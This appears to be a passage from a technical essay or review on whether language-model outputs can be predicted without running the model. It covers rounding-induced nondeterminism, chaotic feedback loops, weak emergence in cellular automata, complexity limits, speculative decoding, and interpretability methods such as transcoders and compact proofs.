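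The differences start with rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits can get two different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but they can still get different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. A forward pass contains a huge number of such sums.

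A server processes many users' requests together, and the GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, may divide up its sums differently when the number of requests changes. The order of additions behind one person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines found that these changes in batch size matter more than the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel processors finish their parts of a sum, which is a common explanation but not the main cause.

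In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change a model's responses. Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, are especially vulnerable. A small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

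Thinking Machines' solution is batch-invariant computation, which keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. Willison (2025) reports that their code runs the open model Qwen3-8B deterministically, and that servers with other kinds of chips have the same problem. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses a separate source of variation, the differences between types of GPU.

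Batch-invariant computation doesn't change the softmax, the activation functions or the normalisation, so the model is as nonlinear as before. But the same prompt now gives the same answer each time.

### Rounding errors inside one forward pass

How much can rounding change before the model picks a token? Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B with 32-bit numbers. They moved a prompt's embedding by tiny amounts and measured how far the final vector moved. They found three regimes:

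- Stable: the smallest changes disappear in rounding, and every bit of the final vector stays the same. For the prompt "The capital of France is", this was true up to about 10⁻¹⁰ on average.
- Chaotic: slightly larger changes survive, but rounding errors determine most of their effect, which no longer depends much on the direction of the change.
- Signal-dominated: for still larger changes, rounding hardly matters, and the model responds more strongly in some directions than in others, as its derivatives predict.

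With more precise numbers, the same regimes appeared at smaller scales.

Islam and colleagues then changed the embedding in a long series of tiny steps. They measured instability by dividing the movement of the final vector by the size of the step. The median was 0 for both models, but the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. They differ so much because the output stays fixed for most steps and occasionally jumps. For example, if 99 steps of 10⁻¹² leave the vector unchanged and one more moves it by 0.0001, the median is 0 and the mean is a million, although the vector has hardly moved. The largest total movement they reported was about 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the top token's lead over the runner-up stayed the same to four decimal places.

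Such small jumps matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted an embedding until the top two logits were nearly equal, then recorded which token won at each point on a surrounding grid with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰. About 16% of neighbouring pairs had different winners. A straight boundary across the same grid would separate less than 1% of them, so the winner is erratic near a tie. Because they constructed these ties, the 16% is not an estimate of how often the winner would change in ordinary text.

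Another of their experiments separates the effects of the model's function from those of rounding. When measured directly, a tiny change in the most sensitive direction appeared to move the final vector by more than 900 times the size of the change. When they added small random noise and averaged over 100 runs, the figure settled near 600, close to the 615 calculated from the model's derivatives. So the function is fairly smooth at this scale, and most of the erratic behaviour comes from rounding. A purely linear model with the same number format would also have rounding steps and unstable ties.

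### A loop without tokens

A language model can become chaotic if its output never has to be a single token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gave a model a fixed prompt followed by one extra vector x. The model calculates its next-token probabilities, and the program averages the embeddings of all the tokens, weighted by those probabilities. This average replaces x, and the calculation repeats:

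x → Σ pₜ(x) eₜ

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t and pₜ(x) is its probability. The program feeds back a mixture of embeddings, so a slight change in the probabilities always changes the next input slightly. In ordinary text generation, by contrast, the context grows with each token, and choosing a single token can remove small errors.

Jones varied the temperature and added a fixed "steering" vector to the residual stream, which changes what the model tends to write without changing its weights. At some settings the loop settled into a cycle, where the most probable token at each step gives a text such as "is it is it is it". At other settings it was chaotic and alternated irregularly between paragraphs beginning "The question" and "The existence". In a wide scan of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, 7% of the settings were chaotic with the usual prompt, and the share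 ranged from 5.9% to 14.9% across all the prompts. Chaos also appeared in much larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B. In one scan of the small model, the median exponent at chaotic settings was 0.30 per step. At that rate, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ would grow to order 1 in about 77 steps.

Jones then ran the small model's loops twice, using 64-bit numbers and changing only how the computer grouped them into batches.

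| Type of loop | Number tested | Runs that separated by more than 1% | Runs whose most probable tokens came to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 192 | 190 | 173 |
| Periodic | 192 | 10 | 7 |

The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their exponents. In the periodic loops, the feedback usually shrank the rounding differences. When Jones kept the matrix sizes the same, so that the order of additions didn't change, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit, including the chaotic ones.

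The chaotic and periodic loops used the same network with the same weights and activation functions, so nonlinearity can't explain why runs separated in some loops and not in others. Numerical precision also affects separation. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, runs separated within a step or two at almost every setting, even periodic ones.

Some features of the loop were predictable. Just beyond the point where a cycle ceases to exist, the loop lingers near where the cycle used to be. Jones used the model's derivatives to forecast how long this would last, and in 42 of 48 cases the forecast was off by no more than one pass of the former cycle. Jones also proved that at a high enough temperature the loop approaches the same state wherever it starts. For the small model, though, the proof applies only to temperatures in the thousands, far above those anyone uses.

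Ordinary text generation is much more stable. When Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 school-level mathematics problems by greedy decoding, writing out its reasoning first, changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 2.3% of its answers. The same change altered 21% of answers under Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds averaged embeddings back into the model. Continuous feedback may not be the cause, because 17.6% of answers still changed when Soft Thinking fed back only the most probable token. Soft Thinking also solved fewer than a third of the problems in this test, compared with 89% for ordinary greedy decoding.

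The same change of batch size altered between 10% and 22% of answers from three reasoning models that picked tokens at random. None of the 477 answers that finished within the length limits in both runs changed, so every change involved at least one run that reached a limit. In a rerun of one model with a longer limit, the change of batch size still altered 17% of answers, so we don't know how often it would affect reasoning that has enough room to finish.

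Jones also tested whether a chaotic loop predicts errors in the model's ordinary answers. Across 4,000 multiplication problems, the model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loops were chaotic. The gap disappeared after Jones controlled for problem difficulty.

### One changed bit before training

Havlík takes his most dramatic example of sensitivity from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* by Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training can matter as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random values. Havlík says that this kind of sensitivity doesn't make a system unpredictable.

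Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network to recognise objects in small pictures. They then retrained it with the same data in the same order and the same random choices, but changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points. By the end of training they were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%. Even so, pairs of networks trained with such one-bit changes disagreed on 10.6% of the test pictures, compared with 10.7% for pairs with completely different starting weights. A small language model gave similar results, but the experiments included no transformers.

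Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference can grow over many thousands of steps. A trained model's weights no longer change, so the experiment is evidence about predicting the result of training, not a finished model's outputs.

Some evidence does link sensitivity to nonlinearity. When Summers and Dinneen trained linear models, changing one bit didn't alter any test predictions, but adding one hidden layer made training unstable. This comparison doesn't show that the activation function caused the instability, because a hidden layer also makes the output depend on products of weights. Even without an activation function, two layers compute W₂W₁x, which is linear in the input x but not in the weights that training adjusts.

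The experiment also required training to be exactly repeatable, so that without the changed bit, the second run would have produced the same network as the first. Across 100 networks with different one-bit changes, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Someone could therefore have predicted the next network's accuracy to within about half a point, but not which pictures it would get wrong.

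## Can an output be known without running the model?

A much smaller model can often guess a large language model's next token correctly, so it is possible to learn something about the large model's output without running it. Nobody has found a method that uses little compute and predicts every output with certainty. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, rules out such a method that works for every possible transformer.

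### Derivable, but only by simulation

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a careful account of facts that people can discover only by running a system. A system's microdynamic is the rule by which its parts change from one step to the next, and its external conditions include its starting state. A macrostate is a large-scale property made up entirely of the states of the parts. It is weakly emergent if people can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step after step and checking whether the macrostate occurs.

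Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, expands irregularly and throws off debris. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows forever was to run it, which showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

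Simulation is supposed to be necessary for any being, however fast it can calculate. If the outcome could be derived another way, it would not be weakly emergent, even if nobody had discovered that derivation. This makes claims of weak emergence hard to prove. Bedau concedes that we generally have no proof, not even for the R pentomino, and relies on empirical support instead.

Bedau also accepts that weakly emergent states are predictable in principle, since someone can run the simulation first, like the engineer who runs a copy of a model at noon. Broad's emergentist would have denied this. But in describing a model of evolution, Bedau attributes the need for simulation to "non-additive interactions" among the parts, which is close to Havlík's explanation for language models. Like the exclusive-or network, though, some systems that run for many steps are non-additive and still have a shortcut.

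### Two rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the previous step. With 1 for black and 0 for white, f(1, 1, 1) is 1, but f(1, 0, 0), f(0, 1, 0) and f(0, 0, 1) are all 0, so the rule is not additive. It still has a shortcut, because after t steps a cell is black exactly when the 2t + 1 cells centred on it were all black at the start. To find a cell's colour after a million steps, we need to check at most 2,000,001 starting cells, whereas a simulation would take about a trillion updates.

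Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. It makes a cell black if exactly one of two conditions held in the previous row: the left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows from a single black cell are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The centre cell's colours begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and show no obvious pattern.

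Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its result with much less work than the process itself takes. Proving that a process is irreducible is difficult, even for rule 30. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) lists as an open problem whether finding the nth colour of the centre cell requires work that grows at least in proportion to n. The proportion of those colours that are black is much easier to forecast. Of the first billion, 500,025,038 are black, so one can expect about half of any long stretch to be black without being able to predict any individual colour. The paper also lists as an open problem whether the proportion approaches exactly one half.

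### Predictable summaries of complicated systems

Physicists rarely need to know what every atom does. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, therefore asked whether automata that seem irreducible have simpler large-scale descriptions. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, using a fixed rule C that discards some of the detail. They then looked for a new automaton B that handles the coarse cells correctly. If A is the original automaton and a its starting row, the requirement is

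C(A run for N × t steps from a) = B run for t steps from C(a)

This has to hold exactly, for every starting row and every t. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, one of the more surprising cases, makes a cell black if the cell and its neighbours were 001, 100 or 111, and the result looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were. The blocks then follow rule 128, which has the easy shortcut, because three neighbouring cells can all be black under rule 146 only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. We can therefore find out whether a block will be entirely black after 3,000 steps just by checking whether the 2,001 blocks centred on it are entirely black at the start.

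However, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, was the only elementary rule with such a proof. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a predictable coarse description of rule 110, but it was trivial. It records only where the pattern 01010 occurs, and it is blank after the first step because the pattern can't occur from then on.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example: an automaton by Albert and Culik whose cells have 14 possible states and which can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its design leaves part of the rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting cells keep their current state, they found a coarse version in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly tracks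 three kinds of persistent structure and ignores the rest. They found no coarse description for 16 rules, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether more computing power would have helped.

These results show that we can't infer weak emergence from a system's complexity, or even from a proof that the system is irreducible. They don't refute Bedau's definition, which applies to one macrostate at a time. Under rule 146, whether a block is entirely black after 3,000 steps is not weakly emergent, although the colour of a single cell may be. A claim of weak emergence without a proof is provisional, since somebody may later find a coarse description that makes simulation unnecessary.

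The definition is less clear when the coarse automaton must also be run step by step. Rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road, in which black cells are cars and a car moves to the right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each pair of cells with the number of cars in it, and the resulting automaton still shows the traffic jams. It has half as many cells and needs half as many steps, so it takes a quarter of the updates. Running it is a simulation, but not of the original cells. If "only by simulation" means only by applying the system's own rule, this fourfold reduction is enough to make the jams non-emergent. If a simulation with slightly fewer updates still counts, someone has to decide how many fewer it would take for the jams to be non-emergent. Bedau says the condition can be more or less strict, but doesn't set a threshold.

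### What would count as a shortcut for a transformer?

Computing one token takes a fixed and known amount of work, and the forward pass always ends after the last layer. The pass needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token, plus some work in the attention heads that grows with the length of the text.

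Irreducibility is usually a claim about what happens as the number of steps grows without limit. Israeli and Goldenfeld call Wolfram's definition "somewhat loose" because it is unclear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. In their longer paper, they treat "irreducible" as equivalent to "undecidable", meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to give the answer in a finite time. The Game of Life is undecidable because no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. A model's next token is always decidable, because the forward pass is an algorithm that finds it.

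Theorists also tend to ignore savings by a constant factor. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some blocks of cells can't occur under rule 110 after the first few steps. Leaving those blocks out of the rule table for blocks of 21 cells shrinks it to about 3% of its size, but Israeli and Goldenfeld don't count this as making the automaton predictable, since the work still grows with the number of steps. When a transformer computes one token, the work doesn't grow in this way, so a shortcut could save only a constant factor. Anyone who says that a model has no shortcut therefore has to say what fraction of the work a shortcut would need to save. Most people would call a method that finds the next token with a tenth of the operations a shortcut, but not a more efficient program that saves 5%.

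Storing the answers to popular questions doesn't count as a shortcut, because a company has to run the model to get them.

Generating a long answer is more like running a cellular automaton, because the program runs the model again for every token. The question about rule 30 then becomes whether anyone can find the thousandth token without first finding the 999 before it.

### One prompt or every prompt

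Finding out something about a model's outputs for all prompts is much harder than computing its output for one prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A computer testing a trillion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁹ of them.

A single run can refute a claim about every prompt, such as that a model never reveals a certain password. Confirming such a claim requires reasoning from the model's structure to cover every prompt, as the formula for rule 128 covers every starting row. The same is true of confirming that a model will recognise cats in new pictures.

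Some facts of this kind are easy to prove. In the earlier example with two-entry vectors, the final matrix has the row (2, 1) for "fish" and (1, 2) for "help". Suppose "food" has the row (1.5, 1.5), the average of the other two. Since logits are dot products with these rows, the logit of "food" is always the average of the logits of "fish" and "help", so it can never be higher than both. We therefore know, without running the model, that greedy decoding will not choose "food" for any of the 10⁹⁴ prompts, except perhaps in an exact tie. Most of what people want to know about a model's behaviour doesn't follow so directly from a few rows of weights.

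Claims about most prompts are easier to support than claims about all of them. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, where small travelling patterns called gliders soon appear in most random starting grids. Running many random grids shows how often this happens, even if nobody can predict what a particular grid will do. If a fault appears in none of 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a chatbot's traffic, engineers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. This limit doesn't apply to prompts designed to cause the fault.

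### What the complexity results cover

Several theorems seem to show that neural networks are unpredictable, but they concern different problems.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking a property of a ReLU network over a whole range of inputs is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output specified as unwanted. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

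The nonlinearity of activation functions makes it harder to prove that a network has a given property for every input. Once we fix which ReLU neurons output zero, the network is affine and the property is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible on-off patterns, while a network without activation functions is affine for every input. Computing a single output still takes only one forward pass.

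Even the harder problem is sometimes manageable. Katz and colleagues were able to check several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLU neurons, because their method can rule out huge numbers of patterns at once. These networks are far smaller than a language model and have no attention heads.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits, small groups of components that account for a behaviour. One example is finding the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. They proved that many versions of this problem are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, and that some remain so even if an approximate answer is good enough. Some less ambitious versions have efficient algorithms. These results are about how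 hard it is to explain an output in terms of a few parts, and someone who only wants to know the output doesn't need that explanation.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer can solve in a single forward pass only problems that a computer with many parallel processors could solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. This assumes that the precision of the numbers the transformer computes with grows only slowly with input length. If certain widely held conjectures are true, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass.

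Written reasoning removes this limit, because the model can use each intermediate step as input for later ones. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that with enough steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

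The best theoretical argument that some outputs have no shortcut starts by supposing that a method could predict the final answer of every reasoning transformer with far less work than the reasoning takes. With suitable weights, a transformer can imitate any step-by-step computation, so the method would speed up all such computations. The time hierarchy theorem rules that out by proving that some problems need more time than others.

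The argument is about the worst case, though. It shows that some combinations of weights and prompts have no large shortcut, but not that any trained model is among them, or that its answers to typical questions are hard to predict. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet if every cell starts white, every cell stays white. In the Game of Life, a square block of four living cells never changes, even though no algorithm can predict the fate of every pattern. Researchers have to measure how predictable a language model's outputs usually are.

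### Guessing with a smaller model

Companies already use small, fast models to predict large models' outputs. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large target model checks them. This saves time because a transformer has to generate tokens one at a time but can check several in a single pass.

With greedy decoding, the program accepts a proposed token if it is the target model's most probable token. With random draws, the rule uses both p(x), the probability that the target model gives to token x, and q(x), the probability that the draft model gives it.

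1. The draft model draws a token x from q.
2. The program accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
3. If it rejects x, it discards the rest of the proposal and draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p − q), so only from tokens that the draft model had underrated.

Suppose the target model gives "fish" 77% and "help" 23%, while the draft model gives them 60% and 40%. The program always accepts "fish" from the draft model. It accepts "help" with probability 0.23/0.40, or 57.5%, and otherwise replaces it with "fish". "Help" therefore appears 40% × 57.5% = 23% of the time, the same as when the target model runs alone.

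The overall chance of acceptance is the overlap between the two distributions, for which *LK Losses* (2026) gives the formula

α = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

Here α is 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83. It reaches 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured how often a small draft model predicted a larger model's next token on 500 mathematics problems. The larger model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The draft model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which needs roughly a fifth of the computation per token. With greedy decoding, the two models' tokens matched 91 to 94% of the time over the first 8,000 tokens. These figures exclude 46 answers that reached the length limit, mostly because the model kept rechecking its work. The tokens in those answers were even easier to predict.

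With sampling at a temperature of 0.6, α averaged about 0.92 on a subset of 100 problems. Each pass of the target model produced almost five tokens on average, out of a possible six.

An α of 0.92 doesn't mean that the draft model correctly predicts 92% of randomly drawn tokens. If both models give two tokens 50% each, α is 1, but using one model to guess the other's next draw will succeed only half the time. α can also be high when the models' most probable tokens differ. If the target favours one token by 51% to 49% and the draft model favours the other by the same margin, α is 0.98. Meng found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the draft model's agreement with the target's top token from 92% to 84%, while α hardly changed.

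The closer the target model's top two tokens are in probability, the more closely a draft model must match the target to guarantee the same top token. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how large the KL divergence between the two models' distributions can be before their top tokens might differ. If the target has only two candidate tokens, at 77% and 23%, any draft model with a divergence below about 0.15 must have the same top token. At 51% and 49%, the limit is 0.0002.

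Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. In Meng's experiment, the program accepted at least 93% of numbers and mathematical operators. For words such as "wait" and "however", which reasoning models often use when reconsidering their approach, α was 0.79. It fell to 0.44 when Meng used a draft model that had not gone through the same reasoning training. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) tested a different pair of models on 200 prompts and found that the type of task predicted acceptance better than how many tokens ahead the draft model was guessing. Conversation had the highest acceptance rate, even though the models' uncertainty was also highest there.

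Meng found that acceptance did not decline over the course of long answers and was slightly higher in the second half. But the draft model always continues text that the target has already accepted, so its mistakes don't accumulate. On its own, it would soon write something different from the target. If it matched each token 93% of the time and its errors were independent, it would match 200 tokens in a row about once in two million attempts. These experiments are therefore evidence of a shortcut for predicting the next few tokens, but not the exact wording of a long answer. The program still has to run the target to be certain about even one token.

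That refutes the claim that we can't know anything about a model's next token without running the model. It doesn't refute a claim of weak emergence in Bedau's sense, because the draft model's guess isn't derived from the target's weights. Meng's draft models never used those weights or trained on the target's outputs. The better of the two did well because it had learned from similar text.

Sharma lists other draft models that reuse parts of the target or predict several tokens from its internal vectors. Those that use the vectors depend on computation the target has already done on the earlier text, so their success is evidence that the vectors contain information about later tokens as well as the next one.

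## How well do existing methods predict outputs from the parts?

Researchers can use a draft model to guess another model's next token without looking at that model's weights. Three lines of research start from the weights. In the first, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, split a model into learned features and trace how these lead to one output. The second uses the weights to prove a minimum accuracy over all of a model's inputs. The third uses them to calculate a network's average output without running it. Only the work on features has been applied to a commercial language model, and it mostly explains outputs that the researchers already have.

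### Features in place of neurons

Neurons are hard to reason with because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a separate network to describe the model's activations with a large dictionary of features. The features are sparse, meaning almost all of them are zero at any given token, and ideally each one stands for something recognisable, such as Texas. A sparse autoencoder reads an activation vector and uses the features to rebuild that same vector. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and rebuilds the MLP's output, so it can take the MLP's place.

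Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, the feature values aₗ and the rebuilt MLP output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Rₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

The R's and D's are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real MLP output, with a penalty for having many active features.

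The researchers' largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, they used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and the error was 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. In the simplest test, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most probable next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This left out the easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

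The figure is low partly because errors compound from layer to layer, as they did when Balogh replaced several MLPs with affine maps.

The replacement model doesn't save computation either, because its attention layers run as usual and the program also has to calculate the values of millions of features. Meng's draft models matched their target's top token far more often and with a fraction of the computation, although their test included many tokens that were easy to predict.

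### An exact match on one prompt

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention weights and normalisation scale factors at their values from that run. They also add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version as a fixed error term.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original model for that prompt. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses. Even if the transcoder's features were always zero, the match would be perfect, because the error terms would supply every MLP's entire output. Like Golden's matrices, the local model has to be rebuilt for each prompt from a run that has already produced the answer.

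Fixing so much helps because it makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. A feature's total input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms, and each earlier feature contributes its value multiplied by a fixed weight. Direct logit attribution splits a logit in this way, and the local model extends the split to every feature. The effects of removing features can still interact because each feature keeps its threshold, as in the earlier example of a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1).

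Ameisen and colleagues draw these influences as an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as edges. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so they remove the less important nodes. The pruned graph usually has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

### Using the graphs to make predictions

Researchers can use the graphs to predict what will happen if they alter the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". If the real model works like this, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. However,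 the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and replacements that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

Some features also indicate words the model has not yet written. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and the next line ended in "rabbit". Suppressing these features or adding others at the line break changed the probabilities of different final words. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. So someone who has run the model on the first line can sometimes predict how the second will end.

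These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is their judgement, not a measured error rate.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the size of an effect became less reliable than its direction.

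The graphs don't explain the attention weights, which are held fixed. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the logit of "Sally" as the next token, but not why the model attended to that word. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads attend to the earlier word, and understanding them lets a person predict that the model will also copy unfamiliar names. When a model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

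### Feature methods in 2026

More recent reports give different figures because they measure agreement differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still puts top-token agreement at about 50% when transcoders replace all the MLPs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used a small set of prompts from its own tasks. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out the easiest tokens, so the higher figure is not evidence that transcoders have become twice as accurate.

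*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches 70 to 80% explained variance on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a "replacement score" of about 0.8. This score is the share of the influence on an output that researchers can trace through features back to the prompt's tokens, rather than to error terms. It doesn't measure how often a replacement model gets the output right, so a graph can score 0.8 even if the replacement model would choose the wrong token without those error terms.

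Ordinary neurons may also be better parts than most researchers had assumed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero. This alone worked badly, and in Gemma 3 4B the error in the MLP outputs was larger than the variance of the original outputs. But after they added a trained linear map to correct each MLP's output, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than with transcoders, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs better.

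Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. Whipp similarly found that the variance an affine map explained was a poor guide to how much replacing the MLP harmed predictions. However, the comparison favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained for reconstruction.

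They also found that many transcoder features depend on the random numbers used to start training. In one set of dictionaries with 32,000 features, about 30% of the features had a close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. With a million features, the share was about 2%. Most of the features that recurred corresponded to a single neuron. To ask whether a model equals the sum of its features, we therefore have to specify which dictionary defines them, just as Hempel and Oppenheim's definition of emergence requires a choice of parts.

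### Proving a minimum accuracy

Explanations of how a model works can look convincing and still be wrong. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for how the same model solved an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare several ways of explaining models and regard compact proofs as a promising one.

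A compact proof uses an explanation of a model's mechanism to establish a minimum accuracy with less computation than testing every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to very small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The main models take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have one attention head, no MLP and no normalisation. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starts, which were correct on average for 99.92% of sequences.

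The models solve the task with a head that attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, a certain calculation never gives a figure higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation on a particular model's weights. The calculation makes up most of the proof, so the number of arithmetic operations in it is a measure of the proof's length.

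The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the input numbers. For example, if the model correctly gives 40 for every sequence related to 7, 12, 40, 3 that contains at most three different numbers, such as 7, 7, 40, 3 and 12, 12, 40, 3, it must also give 40 for the original. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and their count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

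Getting below cubic growth requires more knowledge of the mechanism. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, one case can cover all the numbers that are well below the maximum, on the assumption that the worst of them is present. Each fact about the mechanism lets the proof treat more inputs together, which is why understanding shortens it. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them below cubic growth. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

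| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Below cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Below cubic, without the averaging trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Below cubic, with a crude bound on the direct path from the last token to the logits | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

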